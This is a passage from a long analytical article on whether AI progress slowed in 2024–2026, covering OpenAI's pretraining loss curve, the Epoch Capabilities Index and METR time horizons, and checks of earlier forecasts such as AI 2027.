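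gw has Brockman describing the model as two years of research progress that came to fruition at the same time. If that is accurate, OpenAI's pretraining research did not stop during the flat stretch. Researchers kept finding improvements, but few of them reached a base model that the public could use. Two years before GPT-5.5 is also the starting point of Pachocki's remark. He and Brockman may well have been describing the same situation, with Brockman thinking of the research and Pachocki of how long it took to show.

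### What could have caused the break

There are four main explanations for why OpenAI's loss began to fall so quickly in 2026. They can all be partly true, but they imply different things about what comes next and about whether the earlier slowness was specific to OpenAI.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Whose slowness it was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI repaired its pretraining and used up a backlog of research and computing power | A fast fall that eases off once the backlog is gone | OpenAI's |
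| New servers made larger models affordable | Drops that come with larger, more expensive models | That of any company waiting for the same servers |
| Researchers found better algorithms or better data | Lower loss even at the same size and cost | Everyone's, unless the methods stay secret |
| AI systems sped up the research | A fall that keeps getting steeper, at several companies at once | Everyone's |

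gw proposes the first explanation as the "null hypothesis", the default unless evidence favors a more exciting theory. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a two-year backlog of ordinary human research all at once, and then used a "compute overhang", which is computing power that a company has but has not yet put into a large pretraining run.

The history supports each part of this. Chen said that OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, Brockman described the two years of research, and the GPT-4.5 team had said in early 2025 that computing power no longer held it back. gw also checks the timing and estimates that the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra followed Spud by five to six months. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. The chart has three new points after GPT-5.5, and three such runs would take at least nine months back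 to back. So either some of the runs must have overlapped, as gw allows, or OpenAI must have produced some of the points by continuing to train an existing base model.

gw's account does have a small problem with its starting date. It ties the break to Spud in March 2026, but the first good model on the chart is GPT-5.3-Codex from February. The explanation survives if the repair came first and the scale-up followed, which is also the order in which the press reported Garlic and Spud.

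OpenAI's loss fell by 0.073 in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It then fell by 0.152 in the three years and eight months from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or 0.041 a year. Even with the fast drop in 2026, the average pace since GPT-4 is little more than half the earlier pace. The comparison is weak because it relies on a single early step, and loss becomes harder to lower as it approaches its minimum. Still, it is consistent with the idea that the 2026 drop was mostly delayed progress that might otherwise have come in 2024 and 2025.

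**New servers.** A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. According to a forum argument, OpenAI designed GPT-4o for servers with eight of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, which have a total of 640 gigabytes of fast memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would have to be split over two of these servers, which makes it slower and more expensive to use. Eight of the newer B200 chips have about 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system links 72 chips and can run much larger models efficiently.

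This would explain what happened to GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write a huge number of attempts, so a model that is expensive to run is also expensive to train this way. OpenAI probably did not have enough of Nvidia's new systems working until late 2025. Anthropic and Google did not have to wait for them because they could use other chips, Amazon's Trainium 2 and Google's own TPUs. The GPT-4.5 team's statement about computing power can still be consistent with this, because a company can have enough chips to train a large model once without having the right ones to run it for millions of people.

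Prices give a rough test of the hardware explanation. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1, $14 for GPT-5.2, $15 for GPT-5.4 and $30 for GPT-5.5. The jump at GPT-5.5 fits the idea that hardware determined when OpenAI scaled up. But GPT-5.3-Codex had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2 at the same price, so that first improvement probably came from something other than a larger model.

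**Better algorithms or data.** Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how fast pretraining methods improve. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different texts. The newer texts cut the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

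If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Applying two years of unused research would then have the same effect as using about 3.5 times as much computing power, which gives some idea of how large gw's backlog might be. The estimate is rough because the models studied were far smaller than OpenAI's and the study covers only public methods. The study also gives no reason to expect a sudden break. If methods improve at a steady pace, a company's loss curve bends sharply only when the company stops adopting new methods for a while and then resumes.

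The large share that came from data also fits what the GPT-4.5 team said about running short of good text. OpenAI may have found better ways to collect, filter or generate text, but it has said too little for anyone to check.

**AI may be speeding up the research.** This last explanation would matter most for Pachocki's forecast, because AI that speeds up AI research could keep the acceleration going. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference. METR was also confident that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power did not cause the speedup, according to a statement quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026).

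At OpenAI, though, AI help came too late to explain the start of the break. Dubois and Brockman both say that AI coding became much more useful around December 2025. Garlic was already in post-training by then, so its pretraining was over. dprkay guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in post-training, because the company has to run a long training job first. If that's right, AI help would have begun to affect OpenAI's base models in the spring or summer of 2026 at the earliest, which means GPT-5.6 Sol and later.

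If AI did make a large difference from then on, the loss should have started falling faster. It fell slightly faster, by about 0.012 a month between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about 0.010 a month between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. With so few models, this could easily be due to chance or larger training runs.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that was still going in late 2026, also compares the companies using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI coding tools caused Anthropic's speed-up, it is odd that OpenAI, which had such tools too, did not speed up again. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic started large-scale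 reasoning training later.

This and the loss curves suggest that the two companies made similar improvements in a different order. OpenAI focused heavily on reasoning early, while its base models stood still, and returned to pretraining in 2026. Anthropic kept improving its base models and got its big gain from reasoning later. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a similar explanation for OpenAI from researchers at METR. They hypothesize that models differ both in the quality of their base and in how well they use the extra tokens they write while reasoning, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI. On this view, only OpenAI's pretraining slowed for a time, and there was no general slowdown for Pachocki to be surprised by. The evidence is weaker for 2026, when Anthropic's loss also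 seems to have fallen somewhat faster. A shared cause, such as better chips or AI help with research, may have added to OpenAI's recovery.

OpenAI could settle much of this with data it already has. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI simply trained larger models for longer. If they lie well below it, better methods or data must explain the gap. The start date of each pretraining run would also help, because AI tools can't have contributed much to runs that began before the tools were any good.

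### Why a better base model helps reinforcement learning

A better base model may be more useful than its own scores show. The Decoder suggests that Pachocki's forecast probably rests on the idea that GPT-5.5 could become the foundation for a new generation of more efficient reasoning models, as GPT-4o was for the o-series. The outlet doesn't quote him saying this, but its interpretation makes technical sense.

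Reinforcement learning shifts a model towards attempts that scored well, so it works only if some attempts do. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the training procedure gives it 64 attempts at each problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%. Usually every attempt fails and gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If a better base model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. The better model can therefore learn from nearly eight times as many of these problems with the same amount of computation.

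The difference is even larger on long tasks. If steps are independent and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 100-step task in about 5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 37%. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so the true effect is smaller, but a modest improvement in the base model can still make it possible to train on longer tasks.

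Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. According to Weights & Biases' summary, the GPT-4.5 team found that lower pretraining loss improved a model in every field, while teaching it to reason better in one field did not reliably improve its reasoning in others. That is one reason to expect diminishing returns from reinforcement learning on an old base model. Some forum commenters think OpenAI had reached that point by about GPT-5.1, after a year and a half of building on GPT-4o.

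After the launch, one of them predicted that OpenAI would repeat the pattern by building GPT-5.6 on the same base as GPT-5.5 with more reinforcement learning, reasoning that GPT-5.5 had received only just enough to overtake GPT-5.4. OpenAI's chart shows a loss of 0.828 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.848 for GPT-5.5, which contradicts the prediction that they would share a base. OpenAI had spent a year and a half adding reinforcement learning to GPT-4o's base while hardly changing the base itself, but after GPT-5.5 it kept improving the base as well.

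## Capability tests over the same two years

Pretraining loss measures base models, which few people use. Outside groups test the finished models, after reinforcement learning and other post-training, and progress on those tests looks fast over the two years that Pachocki called slow. Two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, cover the whole period. Each combines many test results into one number per model, and its units are easy to misread.

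### What an ECI point means

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, between the time when nearly every model fails it and the time when nearly every model passes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale, which Epoch AI uses for the ECI. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams.

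Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It leaves out release dates and computing power, so the fit doesn't assume a trend over time.

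Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML tests models on writing machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The table can also be used in reverse, to estimate a model's ECI from its scores. A model that gets 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI probably has an ECI of about 150, but Epoch AI wants at least four scores that aren't close to zero or full marks before it rates a model.

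The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. It therefore makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Differences in score are meaningful, because a five-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts, about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and about 1.5 on WeirdML. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the slope of a trend has no meaning by itself, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. A change in slope is enough to test the first reading of the remark, that progress is slow compared with earlier years.

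Companies can train their models towards popular benchmarks, which inflates the index. Individual scores are also uncertain, especially the older ones. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's measure has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of software and reasoning tasks, then has AI models try the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

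Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at 88% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 12% of those that take four hours. Its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon, read from a curve fitted to the same numbers, is about 23 minutes. Neither horizon measures how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

METR (2026) warns against the common assumption that a five-hour horizon means people can hand over any job of up to five hours. Some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, and a doubled horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate, since the remaining failures tend to be harder to fix. The tasks are also tidier than real work, because a program has to be able to grade them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from ECI scores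 with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

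METR's time-horizon estimates have become less precise as models have improved. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, only seven of the 170 tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or more. METR added longer tasks in an update called Time Horizon 1.1, but models soon caught up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes almost every task, its score depends on the few it fails. In March, METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting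 harder to measure".

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

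### The 2024 speed-up

On 16 April 2026, one week before Pachocki's press call, Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a direct test of whether progress had sped up. The test covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several maths benchmarks, and a similar index from WeirdML V2, a newer version of WeirdML.

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far off its predictions were for the next six months, then added one more model and did the same again. It repeated this on four versions of the data, including one that smooths progress between releases so that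 a company can't appear to speed up just by releasing models more often. It also checked whether leaving out any one data point changed which curve predicted best.

On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others, rather than a single straight line. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for earlier models.

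WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its data best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests the reason may be that models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which is too short a period to rule out a break in the trend.

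Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models but has not settled which part of the change caused it. Within a few months, companies began using far more reinforcement learning, letting models write out long reasoning, and using more computation for each answer. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have been slower on work that is hard to grade, and Pachocki has written that current methods favour what is easy to measure.

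The time horizon rose faster too. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time after the Time Horizon 1.1 update at four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone. Over two years, doubling every seven months gives an 11-fold increase, and doubling every four months gives a 64-fold increase.

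Some of the 2024 rise may have come from the easy stretch that Fithian found. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quotes METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as 4 hours 50 minutes. If horizons had doubled every four months until then, the best models would have been at about six minutes at the start of 2024 and 30 minutes that October, so they would have spent most of the year in the range where extra minutes add little difficulty. This might also explain why a forum reanalysis that repeatedly left out a fifth of METR's data most often put the break around April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. But Fithian's correction moves the speed-up later without removing it, because horizons kept doubling at least as fast in 2025, when every doubling was harder to achieve, and the ECI doesn't use human times.

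Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* say the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, improved quickly up to o3 in April 2025, and then returned to roughly its old slope. They also report that some METR staff suspect the recent 50% figures are noisy. If the 80% plot is the better guide, progress was fast for only part of Pachocki's two years, and the models became better at occasionally finishing long tasks without becoming equally reliable at them.

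The ECI allows the same two-year comparison as OpenAI's losses. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's table in both April 2024 and April 2026, so the figures for those months are the best scores for both the company and the field, although Anthropic and Google each led for a time in between. Epoch's table begins in 2023, so the comparison below uses the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of the GPT-3.5 of spring 2022.

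| Two years to | ECI at the start | ECI at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 113 | 127.6 | about 15 |
| April 2026, just before the launch | 127.6 | 158.6 | 31 |
| April 2026, counting GPT-5.5 Pro | 127.6 | 161.7 | 34 |

By this count, progress in Pachocki's two years was about twice as fast as in the two years before. The count probably understates the earlier progress, because it uses the 2023 update as a stand-in for the 2022 model, which was probably worse. But for the two rises to be equal, the 2022 model would need an ECI of about 97, roughly the level of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, which is implausibly low for the model behind the first ChatGPT.

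Progress on the ECI was slower in the year just before Pachocki's two years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model 13 months later scored only 1.4 points more. If he had made his remark in April 2024 about the previous year, both the loss record and the ECI would have supported it.

The ECI gives less support to the idea that the pace was still increasing when he spoke. Progress on this index sped up once and then held steady, and a straight line fits the best scores since September 2024 well.

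### OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times

According to nostalgebraist's breakdown by company, the 2024 break in the trend of the industry's best scores reflected a change at OpenAI. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled and it overtook every other company, so for a while the industry's best score was OpenAI's. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead.

Epoch AI's table fits this account. From Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year. Anthropic's score was rising somewhat faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up, and nostalgebraist finds that this is still true now that both have.

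Each company doubled its own pace once, so the industry as a whole didn't speed up twice. If it had, nostalgebraist points out, the best scores would now be rising four times as fast as they did originally.

Pachocki's two years therefore have a different shape at each company:

| Company | Best ECI, April 2024 | Best ECI, April 2025 | Best ECI, April 2026, before GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 127.6 | 147.1 | 158.6 |
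| Anthropic | 126.5 | 141.8 | 155.9 |

OpenAI gained 19 points in the first year and 11 in the second, or 15 if GPT-5.5 Pro counts. The first year includes the jump from GPT-4o to the reasoning models, and someone at OpenAI who expected more jumps like it could well have found the second year disappointing. Anthropic gained 15 points in the first year and 14 in the second, though the second figure may be too low because it leaves out Mythos, which has no ECI score.

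METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled since October 2025. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), this estimate comes from AECI, an internal version of the index that includes unreleased models. The factor of two depends on how one draws the lines. dprkay got a good fit by assuming a one-off jump with Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. Outsiders can't easily choose between the two versions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

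### Nearly the same loss, very different scores

OpenAI's models hardly changed in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their ECI scores rose by 27 points. The clearest example is GPT-4o and o3, whose base models differ in loss by only 0.002. Epoch AI's September table lists their ECI scores as 128.8 and 147.1, a slightly smaller gap than Lorica's 127 and 149. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds new results, so old scores change slightly.

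An 18-point gap corresponds to a large difference in expected scores. By the formula above, GPT-4o should score about 3% on ARC-AGI and o3 about 59%. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the expected scores are 21% and 53%.

Five OpenAI models from these 11 months help to show where the gain came from:

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | ECI | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.8 | No |
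| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.7 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.6 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 137.5 | No |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 147.1 | Yes |

GPT-4o and o1 are at the same position on OpenAI's loss chart, but o1 scores 14 points higher, so its extra ability must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.1 and o3 also share a position, so most of the 10-point gap between them must have come from that later work too.

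Reasoning explains only part of the improvement. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, yet it scores 9 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. So about half of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was possible without long reasoning, through other kinds of post-training or newer text that hardly affected OpenAI's loss test. GPT-4.1 also ties with GPT-4.5, whose loss was much lower. OpenAI had put enormous effort into GPT-4.5's base model, and within two months it had matched that model's score with a weaker base and better post-training.

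Kaplan similarly concludes that loss doesn't reflect much of what makes models capable. According to Techkoll's account of Kaplan's December article, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability, on the ECI among other measures, but barely changed loss. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

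Pachocki and his critics could have been looking at different stages of the same models. A researcher who followed the base models saw almost no change until early 2026, while a user who moved from GPT-4o to o3 got a model that could solve problems GPT-4o almost always failed.

### Faster falls in loss, but no faster rise in scores

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before. Test scores did not start rising faster, although one would expect them to. Neither the ECI nor METR's own composite index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a break at that time.

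The rates for OpenAI's main models make the point:

| Period | Fall in loss per year | Rise in ECI per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.008 | 2 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.010 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 0.104 | 13 |

The ECI began rising faster in 2024, while the loss kept falling slowly. Once the loss began to fall ten times as fast, the ECI rose slightly more slowly than before. This is unlikely to be just noise in the index. If OpenAI's pace on the ECI had doubled after GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 171. It scored 161, and the top of its 90% interval is 164.

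Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, tried to explain this mismatch on 5 December 2026 with a hypothesis about OpenAI's shifting balance between a good base and good use of reasoning tokens. According to Techkoll, they think progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores even when the base hardly changes. Models can use their tokens flexibly in both indexes, so the scores reflect the combined effect of the base and token use.

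Two models can both score 60% on a test in different ways. In a made-up example, the first answers 30% of the questions immediately and another 30% by reasoning at length. The second has a better base model and answers 50% immediately, but only another 10% by reasoning. Despite their equal scores, the second would do far better on a loss test. According to METR, OpenAI's models moved towards the first type in 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning trained them to reason at length. In 2026, more of the improvement came from the base model.

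The researchers call this a possible explanation, and they published it as a note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than a report. It easily explains 2024. It explains 2026 only if, by coincidence, gains from better use of tokens slowed by about as much as gains from better base models increased. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from the first kind of work to the second, or if it released models on new bases before reinforcement learning was complete.

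There are other possible explanations. dprkay suspects that indexes like the ECI may be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and companies train with the benchmarks in mind. That bias could hide a real acceleration. A fall in loss may also improve scores on these tests less than its size suggests, since GPT-4.5's lower loss gave it no advantage over GPT-4.1.

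OpenAI or an outside tester could check METR's explanation by giving every model the same output token limit and gradually lowering it. If METR is right, the 2026 models should stand out most at the lowest limits. WeirdML V2 is weak evidence in the same direction, because it is the only test in Epoch AI's study that limits attempts and tools, and also the only one without a 2024 speed-up. But it restricts the number of submissions more than the amount of reasoning, so it isn't a clean test.

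### Whether companies bought the gains with more computation

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and those tokens cost money. Toby Ord, who also questioned OpenAI's loss curve, has argued that this kind of inference scaling drove most of the recent gains. If he is right, the rapid rise in scores in 2024 and 2025 overstates how much the models improved, and progress should slow once generating more tokens becomes too expensive.

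Test results support the objection. On AIME, a maths contest often used to test AI, giving a model about 100 times as much computation per question typically raises its score from 20% to 80%. A rise that large on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope corresponds to about 13 ECI points, nearly the whole gap between GPT-4o and o1.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cited the cost of running models on METR's tasks to reply that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable inference scaling. A reader of the reply suggested checking whether costs double faster than time horizons, since the objection holds only if they do. Longer tasks are worth more, so they can justify higher costs. If one model costs $1 to run on a half-hour task and a later model costs $10 to run on a five-hour task, spending per task has risen tenfold but is still the same share of what a person would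 earn for the work.

OpenAI's Pro versions of some models use more computation on each answer, but in Epoch AI's table they score only slightly higher than the standard versions. GPT-5 Pro leads GPT-5 by 0.3 points, GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 1.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 3.0. The largest lead equals about 11 weeks of progress at 14 points a year. If computation per answer were the main source of progress, the leads should be much larger. The standard versions already reason at length, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much models gained from the first step, from no reasoning to a lot of it.

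The performance of a cheap model also suggests that higher spending is not the only way to reach a given score. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.4, scored 146.3 in March 2026, less than a point below o3, which had been the best model in the table 11 months earlier.

Ord's argument is strongest for the jump from GPT-4o to o1, when OpenAI's models first began to reason at length. But computation explains only part of that jump, because a model gains little from thousands of extra tokens until it has been trained to detect its mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning.

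## What forecasters had expected

Whether progress was *surprisingly* slow depends on what people had predicted. Several groups made numerical forecasts for 2025 or 2026 and later checked them. Most of these forecasts were made at the end of 2024 or later, so they are of little use for judging the first months of Pachocki's period.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight of its main predictions. By mid-2026, three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, which has little to do with how fast AI improves. Someone who shared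 Aschenbrenner's very high expectations in 2024 would therefore have had no obvious reason to be disappointed two years later.

### Faster than the trend, slower than the fast forecasts

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reviewed the year so far in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had earlier found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, because AI companies were about to do far more reinforcement learning and might also get very large training runs to work. In that case, he thought, the best models might by August have a 50% time horizon of eight hours and solve most of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and 75–80% of Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

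Instead, Greenblatt found that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress was around 50% faster than the long-run trend but much slower than in the fast scenario. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, so reaching eight hours would take nearly two more doublings, or about eight months at the 2025 pace.

The faster pace might have been temporary. Greenblatt thought the data fitted a one-time bump when o3 came out in April, followed by progress close to the historical average. He saw no very large jumps, although companies were using much more reinforcement learning. He also noted that pretraining seemed to bring smaller returns than before.

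He therefore lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. His main reason was that models would probably need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, and would probably still need more than a year after that to automate research engineering. To reach month-long tasks by then, the length of tasks that models can complete would have to double every 96 days. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%, because steady growth in 2025 also made it less likely that progress had run out shortly after GPT-4. When a reader suggested that he was overreacting to a single disappointing model, Greenblatt replied that most of the change came from 2025 as a whole.

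His new forecast was a doubling about every 170 days, which soon looked too slow. At that rate, a horizon of a little over two hours in August 2025 would have grown to just under five hours by early February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours, and even the low end of its wide interval was 5.3 hours. The comparison is rough because METR updated its task set between the two dates. Still, the eight-hour horizon seems to have arrived about six months later than in the fast scenario.

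A more detailed scenario of fast progress had a similar record. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of progress on each numerical prediction with the scenario's pace. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, though the individual measures differed a lot.

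| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon for coding | A central path from the project's model | 1.04 times that pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The time-horizon graph that the project originally published with the scenario contained an error and rose too steeply. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, so readers who remember it would call progress slow. The corrected model's prediction was almost exactly right.

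The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a pace of 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The project preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power.

One of the lowest scores, 0.17, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The forecast was wrong about that starting point, but the low score doesn't mean that AI's help grew slowly.

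The graders also thought, though they were very unsure, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5. If they were right, the scenario overestimated growth in the size of training runs, where OpenAI's own record was flat. However, they judged their predictions about how people would use AI fairly accurate. They had expected coding agents to save people hours or even days, and general-purpose assistants to be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

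Other checks gave somewhat higher figures. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put events about one month behind the scenario six months after its publication, which implies a pace of a little over 0.8. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the project's own estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9. That rise may be partly because the new grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified.

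Progress at a pace below 1 is slower than the *AI 2027* scenario but could still be faster than one of its writers expected. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, while the scenario had it in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that milestone would come in early 2028.

### Benchmark scores and revenue

Scenarios like these are a demanding standard because they describe a fast future in detail. A survey better shows what a larger group considered most likely. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of 421 respondents with the results.

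| Benchmark | What models have to do | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real programming problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
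| FrontierMath | Extremely hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two, and too high only on SWE-bench Verified. Models made 56% of the expected gain on SWE-bench Verified and 174% of the expected gain on Cybench. The starting scores include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

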